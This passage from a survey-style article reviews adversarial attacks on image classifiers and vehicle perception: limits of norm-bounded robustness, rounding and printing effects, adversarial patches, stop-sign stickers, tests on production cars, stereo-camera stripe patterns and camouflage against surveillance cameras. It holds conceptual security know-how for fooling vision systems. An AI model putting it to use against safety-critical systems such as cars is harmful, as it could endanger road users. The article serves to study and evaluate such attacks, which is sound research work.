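where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated. The first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow, but E remains. Converted to accuracy, the fit levels off near 90% at ε = 8/255. Getting close to that limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while the leading model took a little over 10²¹. Extending a curve across nine orders of magnitude is risky, and a better architecture or training method could change it.

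To test whether people could do better, the researchers then had three members of their team and GPT-4 label the 2,629 altered images that fooled their best model. The people were right on about 64% of these images on average. If they had labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit for networks.

Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the images as invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. They kept an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the labellers agreed on the same wrong class, so the attack had effectively changed the image to show a different object.

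This challenges the usual justification for the budget, that a change of 8/255 is too small to alter what a picture shows. On these 32 × 32 images, changes of that size altered or obscured the object in about 7% of the test set. A robust accuracy of 100% may therefore be neither possible nor desirable at this budget.

However, the human figure is not a robust accuracy, because the attack targeted the network. Perturbations designed to fool people might have fooled them more often. The participants also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so the attack doesn't explain all their errors on the altered ones. Removing the invalid images increases the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, but this correction could only raise the score, because the team looked for invalid images only among the model's failures.

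### Other norms and larger budgets

A model that is robust at one budget is also robust at every smaller one, but it may not be robust at a larger one. The three-pixel model, for example, is robust at ε = 0.03 but not at ε = 0.04.

Robustness in one norm guarantees only limited robustness in another. An L2 perturbation can put its whole length into one pixel value, so L∞ robustness at 8/255 guarantees L2 robustness only up to 0.031, about a sixteenth of RobustBench's L2 limit for CIFAR-10. An L∞ perturbation can change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so L2 robustness at 0.5 guarantees L∞ robustness only up to 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3 grey levels.

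In tests, a model trained against attacks in one norm can be more robust to other norms than geometry guarantees. AdvXL was trained only on L∞ attacks, yet its robust accuracy on ImageNet exceeded the previous best for models trained that way by about 14 points under L2 and 13 points under L1. Singh, Croce and Hein found that replacing the first layer of a transformer or similar network with a small stack of convolutions also improved robustness to L1 and L2 attacks not used in training. Still, Talluri reports a "multi-norm worst-case gap" averaging 23.5 points across ten CIFAR-10 models, which suggests that an attacker who can choose the norm does considerably more damage.

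Some changes don't fit any small norm budget. A viewer would hardly notice a picture moving sideways by one pixel, but the move can turn a black pixel next to a white edge completely white, a change 32 times the usual L∞ budget. MultiRobustBench tests models against nine kinds of attack, including elastic distortion, recolouring and changes to JPEG data, at 20 strengths each. It ranks models separately by average and by worst-case performance, because a model with a good average can still have one attack that always works against it.

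### Fog, noise and new photographs

Corruption tests apply blur, noise, weather effects and similar changes to images without an attacker choosing the worst case. CIFAR-10-C is a standard set of such images, and the score is the average accuracy over all types and strengths. Croce and colleagues list these results:

| Model | Unaltered images | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet | 94.78% | 73.46% |
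| Adversarial training, L∞ | 92.23% | 82.82% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 95.74% | 88.23% |
| Leader, built from compressed networks | 96.56% | 92.78% |

Both adversarially trained models are larger than the standard one and had extra data, so their training method may not account for all of their advantage. The average also hides failures on individual corruptions. On 1,000 images with the heaviest fog, the standard model was 74.4% accurate, while three L∞-robust models scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. On the ImageNet version of the test, an L∞-robust WideResNet scored 36.09%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 39.48%.

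Results on natural photographs from other collections are similarly hard to interpret. Croce and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 models on two collections with the same classes, one gathered by repeating the original procedure and one drawn partly from another source. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to be more accurate on both, but they also tended to be more accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and that alone could explain the pattern.

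In *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, Herrmann (2022) reports that training with perturbations that combine coarse and fine patterns improved ImageNet accuracy on corrupted images, sketches and artistic renderings more than training with perturbations of individual pixels.

### The dispute over small perturbations

Critics of norm-bounded tests object that few real attackers face such a limit. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, add a border or write text across it, and has no reason to keep every pixel within eight grey levels of the original. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign doesn't control the pixel values at all. Critics also object that norms measure visual similarity badly. The one-pixel shift is harmless but exceeds the budget, while the invalid CIFAR-10 images contain harmful changes that fall within it.

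Defenders of the tests value their precision. Two laboratories can apply the same budget to the same images and check each other's results, including whether a successful attack stayed within the budget. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations "necessary but not sufficient". They also point to uses outside security, such as networks that adapt better to new tasks or are easier to interpret.

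L∞ robustness is necessary for a model that has to withstand an attacker who can set pixel values directly. A low score reveals a real weakness in such a model, but every other kind of attack remains untested even when the score is high. For a filter whose users mainly crop and overlay pictures, a test with those changes would be more informative than another point of L∞ robustness, particularly if that gain lowers ordinary accuracy. Croce and colleagues warn that doing well on their benchmark doesn't guarantee safety in deployment.

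Bartoldson and colleagues want attacks to produce only images that still fit their original labels. This would remove the invalid images but lose much of the precision that defenders value. A computer can check an L∞ budget with one subtraction per pixel value, but deciding whether a blurred shape is still a horse requires a person, or another classifier that an attack might fool.

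## From digital attacks to physical objects and deployed systems

An attack run in a library produces an array of decimal numbers, which the software feeds straight back to the model. To attack a deployed system, someone has to save the image to a file and then upload or print it. The system may compress, resize or photograph the image before the classifier runs. Each of these steps alters the perturbation. Many products also combine the classifier's output with other information before acting.

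### Rounding to whole grey levels

Saving an image to an ordinary file rounds each value to a whole grey level, which is a multiple of 1/255 on the 0–1 scale. Any change smaller than half a grey level is therefore lost. For example, if an attack changes a value from 120 to 120.4, the file will contain 120.

Rounding pixel values to whole levels does little to weaken L∞ attacks with the usual budgets. FGSM with ε = 8/255 moves each value by eight whole levels, unless the value reaches the limit of the pixel range. Carlini and Wagner report that rounding rarely affects the success rate of FGSM at ε = 0.1. Rounding affects minimum-norm attacks more because they look for tiny changes. On a 224 × 224 colour image, an L2 perturbation of length 0.76 changes each value by half a level if it is spread evenly, so rounding would completely remove a shorter one spread the same way. The white-box Carlini-Wagner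 attack on Inception-v3 used as the comparison for ZOO needed a length of only about 0.4 over 268,203 values, which is about a fifth of a level each if spread evenly. Real perturbations are uneven, so some of the larger changes survive rounding.

The three-pixel model shows how rounding can undo an attack. Measure its margin in units of 1/255, so that one grey level on the three pixels changes it by 2, 1 and 4 units, and take an image with a margin of 5. DeepFool's formula, with its 2% overshoot, gives the first row:

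| Version | Change in grey levels | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| before saving | −0.49, +0.24, +0.97 | −0.1 |
| rounded to the nearest level | 0, 0, +1 | 1 |
| rounded, then one pixel changed by one level | −1, 0, +1 | −1 |
| each value rounded in the direction that helps the attack | −1, +1, +1 | −2 |

The third row shows Carlini and Wagner's fix, which ignores the whole-number requirement during the search and then rounds the result. If rounding has weakened the attack, they change one pixel value at a time until it works again. This never failed in their tests. The fourth row follows the idea in *DMS* (2024), which uses the gradient to decide whether each value goes up or down.

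Some software drops the decimals instead of rounding when it saves an image as 8-bit pixel values, so a value that should be 128 but comes out of 32-bit arithmetic as 127.99999 is saved as 127. Rounding can also push a perturbation over its budget, ε. If ε is 0.03, or 7.65 grey levels, a change of that size becomes 8 levels in the file, or 0.0314.

A tester whose threat model involves image files should therefore save each altered image, load it with the target's own code, and check both the label and the size of the change. If the model no longer misclassifies the saved image, the robust accuracy figure is still valid, because its definition allows any pixel value between 0 and 1, but the test hasn't shown that an attack using an image file would work.

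Compression and resizing alter an image more than rounding does. JPEG describes each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns and rounds the amount of each pattern, usually most heavily for the finest ones. Shrinking an image to half its width and height can average each group of four pixels into one. If an attack changed the four pixels by +8, −8, −8 and +8, the changes cancel, but if it changed all four by +8, the averaged pixel still differs by +8.

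### Printing the image and photographing it

Until 2016, researchers studying adversarial examples for neural networks assumed that the attacker could write directly to the model's input. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested what happens when the model instead receives photographs of printed adversarial images. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool Inception-v3, without trying to make the perturbations robust to printing or photography. They then printed the images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a handheld phone in normal indoor light. Codes in the corners of each page let software crop the pictures.

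The table gives their results for ε = 16 grey levels, with 102 randomly chosen images per attack. The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial examples that the model classifies correctly after being printed and photographed. The third attack takes small steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability.

| Attack | Accuracy, digital | Accuracy, photographed | Destruction rate |
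|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| BIM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The order of the attacks reversed on printed images, where the attack that was by far the strongest digitally was the weakest. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the subtlety of its perturbations. They repeated the test with images that the model had misclassified with at least 80% confidence before printing. FGSM's destruction rate fell to 5.1%, while the least-likely-class attack's rose to 87.5%. High confidence on a digital image is therefore a poor predictor of whether an adversarial example will survive printing.

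Kurakin and colleagues say that an attacker using FGSM could expect the model to misclassify about two thirds of the photographs of altered images. That figure includes ordinary errors. In the same test, the model correctly classified only 79.8% of the photographs of unaltered images, so the perturbation accounts for about 43 percentage points of the error rate.

They also applied transformations one at a time to 1,000 digital images. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and BIM examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80–90% of the examples from iterative attacks.

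*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that FGSM and PGD perturbations, at budgets from 2 to 16 grey levels, did not survive printing, and the model classified the photographs correctly. The main obstacle was distortion from the printer, which was not made for photographs. The researchers then computed the loss from the model's output on the photographed print and used BPDA, the approximation that defeats rounding defences, to pass the gradient back through the camera and printer. Accuracy fell to zero in many cases. The new images worked poorly as attacks in digital form because they had been fitted to that printer and camera.

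Whether a faint perturbation survives printing depends on the attack, the equipment, and whether the attacker can model that equipment.

### Patches and the end of the visibility limit

An attacker who doesn't need to hide the change can make a larger one. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) replaced a small part of the scene and set no limit on how much its pixels could change, so the size of the patch, rather than ε, limits the attack.

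The patch also has to work on scenes the attacker has never seen. Brown and colleagues therefore optimised one patch p over many images x, positions l and transformations t, such as rotation and scaling:

maximise the average of log P(target class | image x with patch p, transformed by t, at position l)

The patch is optimised with the averaging method that attacks use against randomised defences, but here the background varies too. In a demonstration by Brown and colleagues, VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker of the patch next to the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. An ImageNet classifier must choose one label even when a picture contains several objects, and Brown and colleagues believe the patch works because it is more salient to the network than any real object. A picture of a real toaster,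 printed at the same size as the patch, was much less effective.

The researchers trained patches on four networks and tested them on a fifth, using 400 randomly chosen images for each patch size. These patches had to be considerably larger than the changes an untargeted attack needs on a single image. A patch also fooled a commercial phone app it was not designed for, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

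Printed patches need further constraints. *Adversarial Patch* has no printability term, and its developers suggest that this may explain the weak result on the app. Other attacks penalise colours that a printer can't reproduce. For each colour in the patch, they multiply its distances from all the printable colours. The product is zero if the colour matches a printable one and grows as the colour gets further from all of them. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) adds that the camera's distance and angle change the patch's apparent size, which can destroy fine detail. It also observes that real-world tests of patches are usually limited, and that researchers usually describe the results instead of measuring them.

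### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) ran the best-known physical experiment in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They optimised a perturbation over photographs of real signs, taken at different distances and angles, and over artificial changes in brightness and position. Because an attacker can't control the background, they used a mask to confine the changes to the sign. The mask also shaped the changes to look like graffiti.

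The researchers built two classifiers. One recognised 17 kinds of American road sign with 91% accuracy. The other used German signs, with American stop signs replacing the German ones, and had 95.7% accuracy. The table shows how often a stop sign received the speed limit label the attacker wanted.

| Change to the sign | Classifier | Stationary camera | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
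| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 66.7% | not tested |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Each figure for the stationary camera comes from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet from the sign. Some successes were narrow. At 5 feet and an angle of 45 degrees, the American classifier gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31.

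The car carried a smartphone and travelled at up to 20 miles an hour. The researchers cut the sign out of every tenth video frame by hand and gave it to the classifier, which therefore did not have to locate it. When they cropped the pictures semi-randomly, the targeted success rate of the black and white stickers averaged 70% on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. They also had full access to both models. Lu and colleagues reported in 2017 that altered signs did not fool the detectors of the time, which locate objects as well as classify them. Eykholt and colleagues later extended their attack to one such detector, YOLO.

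The experiment showed that a few stickers can control a classifier's output across a wide range of distances and angles. It didn't involve a car's own software.

### Thirty attacks on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested the software in commercially sold cars. The study appeared at NDSS, a security conference, in 2025. The team borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the fifteen best-selling in the United States. They report the results for each model anonymously under an agreement with the manufacturers.

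The team chose the three published attacks that aim to hide a sign and had already transferred between models in physical tests. One was Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attack. None had public code, so the team rebuilt all three and consulted the original researchers. They computed each attack on two surrogate detectors. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, with one car recognising both. Three attacks, two surrogates and five pairs of car and sign make 30 combinations, and the team tested each in three drives.

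| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Only 6.67% of the attacks succeeded, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The two successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car on all three runs. A tester could not have predicted from the published figures which attacks would work. An attack with a published transfer rate below 20% worked every time against one product, while the attack with the highest rate failed against every product.

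Three runs are weak evidence about a single combination. An attack that works a quarter of the time would fail all three runs in 42% of such tests. But if the true success rates were anywhere near 50%, chance could not explain 84 failures in 84 runs across 28 combinations.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That share includes every car sold by five brands, although they tested one model from each of four, so "at least" is too strong. They also tested only on sunny afternoons at 5 miles an hour. Slow driving gives the car more time to detect the sign, which may have made the sign harder to hide.

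Papers on attacks against remote image services have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. According to *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, common mistakes in those evaluations exaggerate how well the attacks work, and the attacks are less effective against real cloud services.

### Physical tests in 2026

Recent studies have demonstrated strong physical attacks on research systems and some commercial sensors. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers varied brightness, contrast, scale and blur while optimising patches, then displayed the patches on a phone screen in front of a test vehicle that would otherwise have driven straight ahead. As they switched between patches for left, straight and right, the vehicle steered accordingly and completed the whole sequence in both test environments.

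*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) put camouflage on a 1:18 scale model car and fooled three groups of models between 66% and 73% of the time. The same camouflage fooled them more often in simulation, which the researchers attribute to differences between the simulated and real scenes. The scale model also did not test the effects of full-size distances and weather.

Full-size tests are harder to arrange. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) tested patches printed on coated paper and placed on or around real cars. The researchers filmed the cars, both parked and moving, in sun and shade, from about 40 metres up a building and from a drone at 60 metres.

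The study with the clearest effect on commercial hardware, *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026), used no adversarial machine learning. A stereo camera estimates distance by finding the same point in its left and right images and measuring how far it has shifted. The study found that repeating patterns can disrupt this matching because of how these cameras sample pixels and calibrate the two images. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes the patterns as black and white stripes.

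On the ZED2, a popular commercial stereo camera, the attack could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. In a real driving test, half a second of interference triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. In simulation, the attack worked at speeds up to 40 kilometres an hour. Deep learning models that estimate depth had a similar weakness, and the existing defences tested didn't help. These systems estimate distance instead of choosing a class, so a classifier's robust accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

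### What surrounds the classifier

A deployed system may crop, resize, sharpen or compress an image before classifying it, and an outsider usually doesn't know the details of this processing. This hinders an attacker whose perturbation depends on exact pixel values, but it doesn't reliably protect the model. For example, adding a rounding step to the three-pixel model in an earlier section made that model easier to fool.

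Systems that work on video also combine predictions over time, and some track an object between frames. Three of the four cars in Wang and colleagues' study stored a sign's type and position until they had passed that position. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. The three cars still responded to the sign.

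This memory affects hiding a sign and faking one in opposite ways. To hide a sign, the attack has to work every time the car could detect it. To fake one, it has to work only once. If a car has n independent chances and the attack succeeds each time with probability p, then

P(hiding) = pⁿ and P(faking) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack has a p = 0.5 chance of working in each of n = 5 independent views, hiding a sign in all five succeeds 3% of the time, and faking one in at least one view succeeds 97% of the time. Successive views of a sign are not independent, so the real difference will usually be smaller. Still, when Wang and colleagues accounted for the system's memory of signs it had already detected, some hiding attacks with published success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

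But memory can't be the main reason the attacks failed on the road. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign recognition, and the only car the attacks fooled had memory. Differences between the surrogate models and the cars' own models are at least as likely an explanation.

Whether an attack changes how a car drives also depends on planning and control. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss more than 70% of objects but had no effect on the full driving system. It also cites work in which patches on the road surface steered cars out of their lane before a driver could react. A high success rate against one component is therefore weak evidence of how an attack will affect the vehicle.

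Extra sensors can provide readings that contradict a fooled camera's, but each sensor can also be attacked. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) put the perturbation on the camera itself, and a single sticker caused a chosen error for an object seen at several angles and sizes. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, describes an attack by researchers in Munich, who placed tape over a camera or a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Both attacks require touching the vehicle, which is a serious limit for most attackers but a small one for someone who can walk up to a parked car.

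Online services have defences that don't depend on the model's robustness. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that send huge numbers of requests, as most query-based methods do. Deep learning is used mainly in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision is delayed and draws on several layers, so a spammer can't tell which part of a message caused it, or even whether a model was involved.

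Human review is the remaining safeguard. Experts review pages that the phishing detector in the same study can't classify confidently. A person would probably notice a large patch, but Brown and colleagues point out that many systems run without anyone looking at each input, and that a viewer might mistake a patch for art.

### Do real attackers use gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that they could trace to adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning model detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the model could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found evasion techniques that had been in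 use for decades.

That sample contains only pages close to the detector's decision boundary, so it would miss a page that an attacker had optimised until the detector confidently classified it as legitimate. The sample therefore shows that low-effort methods work, but it can't show that nobody uses high-effort ones.

A 2021 competition better illustrates why an attacker might not bother with gradient-based attacks. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector without seeing how it worked, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit a solution. The third-placed team used 608 and was the first to finish. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries, but ranking these teams by time would have given a different order. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on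 adversarial machine learning from the leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021 and found only three that gave a cost in money.

Practitioners also reported few attacks. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), three respondents, or 2.1%, described an evasion attack on their systems and two described poisoned training data. Some respondents weren't sure that what they had seen was deliberate. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) found that only six of the organisations interviewed, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. Many security analysts assumed that frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow were already secure against such attacks.

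Most of this evidence predates 2023. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the conclusion for systems that detect network intrusions, but it relies on work by Apruzzese and colleagues rather than a new search.

By August 2026, people outside research laboratories were openly trying to fool surveillance cameras. Many were reacting to Flock, an American company whose roadside cameras record passing vehicles. *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026) reports that Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity researcher, designs patterns for clothing and car wraps that can hinder some surveillance algorithms. *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (TechSpot, 2026) reports a trial on a full-size car. *Project noRecognition* (Paganini, 2026) reports that one such project tested 31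 million patterns, with promising results but significant gaps between simulation and real use.

These are public demonstrations, and none of the reports establishes that a pattern reliably defeats the cameras on the street. They do show that interest in evading deployed vision systems with optimised patterns now extends beyond academic papers. Schappert (2026), in *Fighting Flock*, found the same people testing a simpler method, physical barriers, alongside AI-generated patterns.

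### Why there are so few known cases

One explanation is that nobody would notice such an attack. To the owner of a system, a successful adversarial example looks like any other misclassification, and if the perturbation is faint, even someone who looks at the stored image won't see it. A company that does discover an attack may have reasons to keep quiet. *Industry Perspectives* supports the idea that attacks would go unnoticed, because most of the security engineers it covered could not detect or respond to attacks on machine learning. Apruzzese and colleagues accept the point, writing on their conference poster that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

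Direct evidence supports the other explanation, that easier methods already work. Phishing pages get past a commercial detector with old tricks, stripes mislead a stereo camera, and a cover over a number plate needs no optimisation. Attackers also have expenses beyond computing time. A practitioner quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues says the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature.

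Both explanations are probably true, but the second explains more of what researchers have observed. It also fits the competition, where skilled people with a clear incentive and a detector to query still chose to rely on their own expertise. Poor detection explains why the record can't rule out gradient attacks, but it gives no reason to think they are common.

A system without gradients may still have adversarial examples. An attacker can use random search instead of gradients, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out for malware.

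The relative effort required may also have changed since the evidence was collected. If engineering took the most effort in 2022, coding agents have since made it much easier, and the early agents in AutoAdvExBench could already break some published defences by themselves. Apruzzese and colleagues call for forensic methods to determine from a stored input whether someone had optimised it to fool a model.
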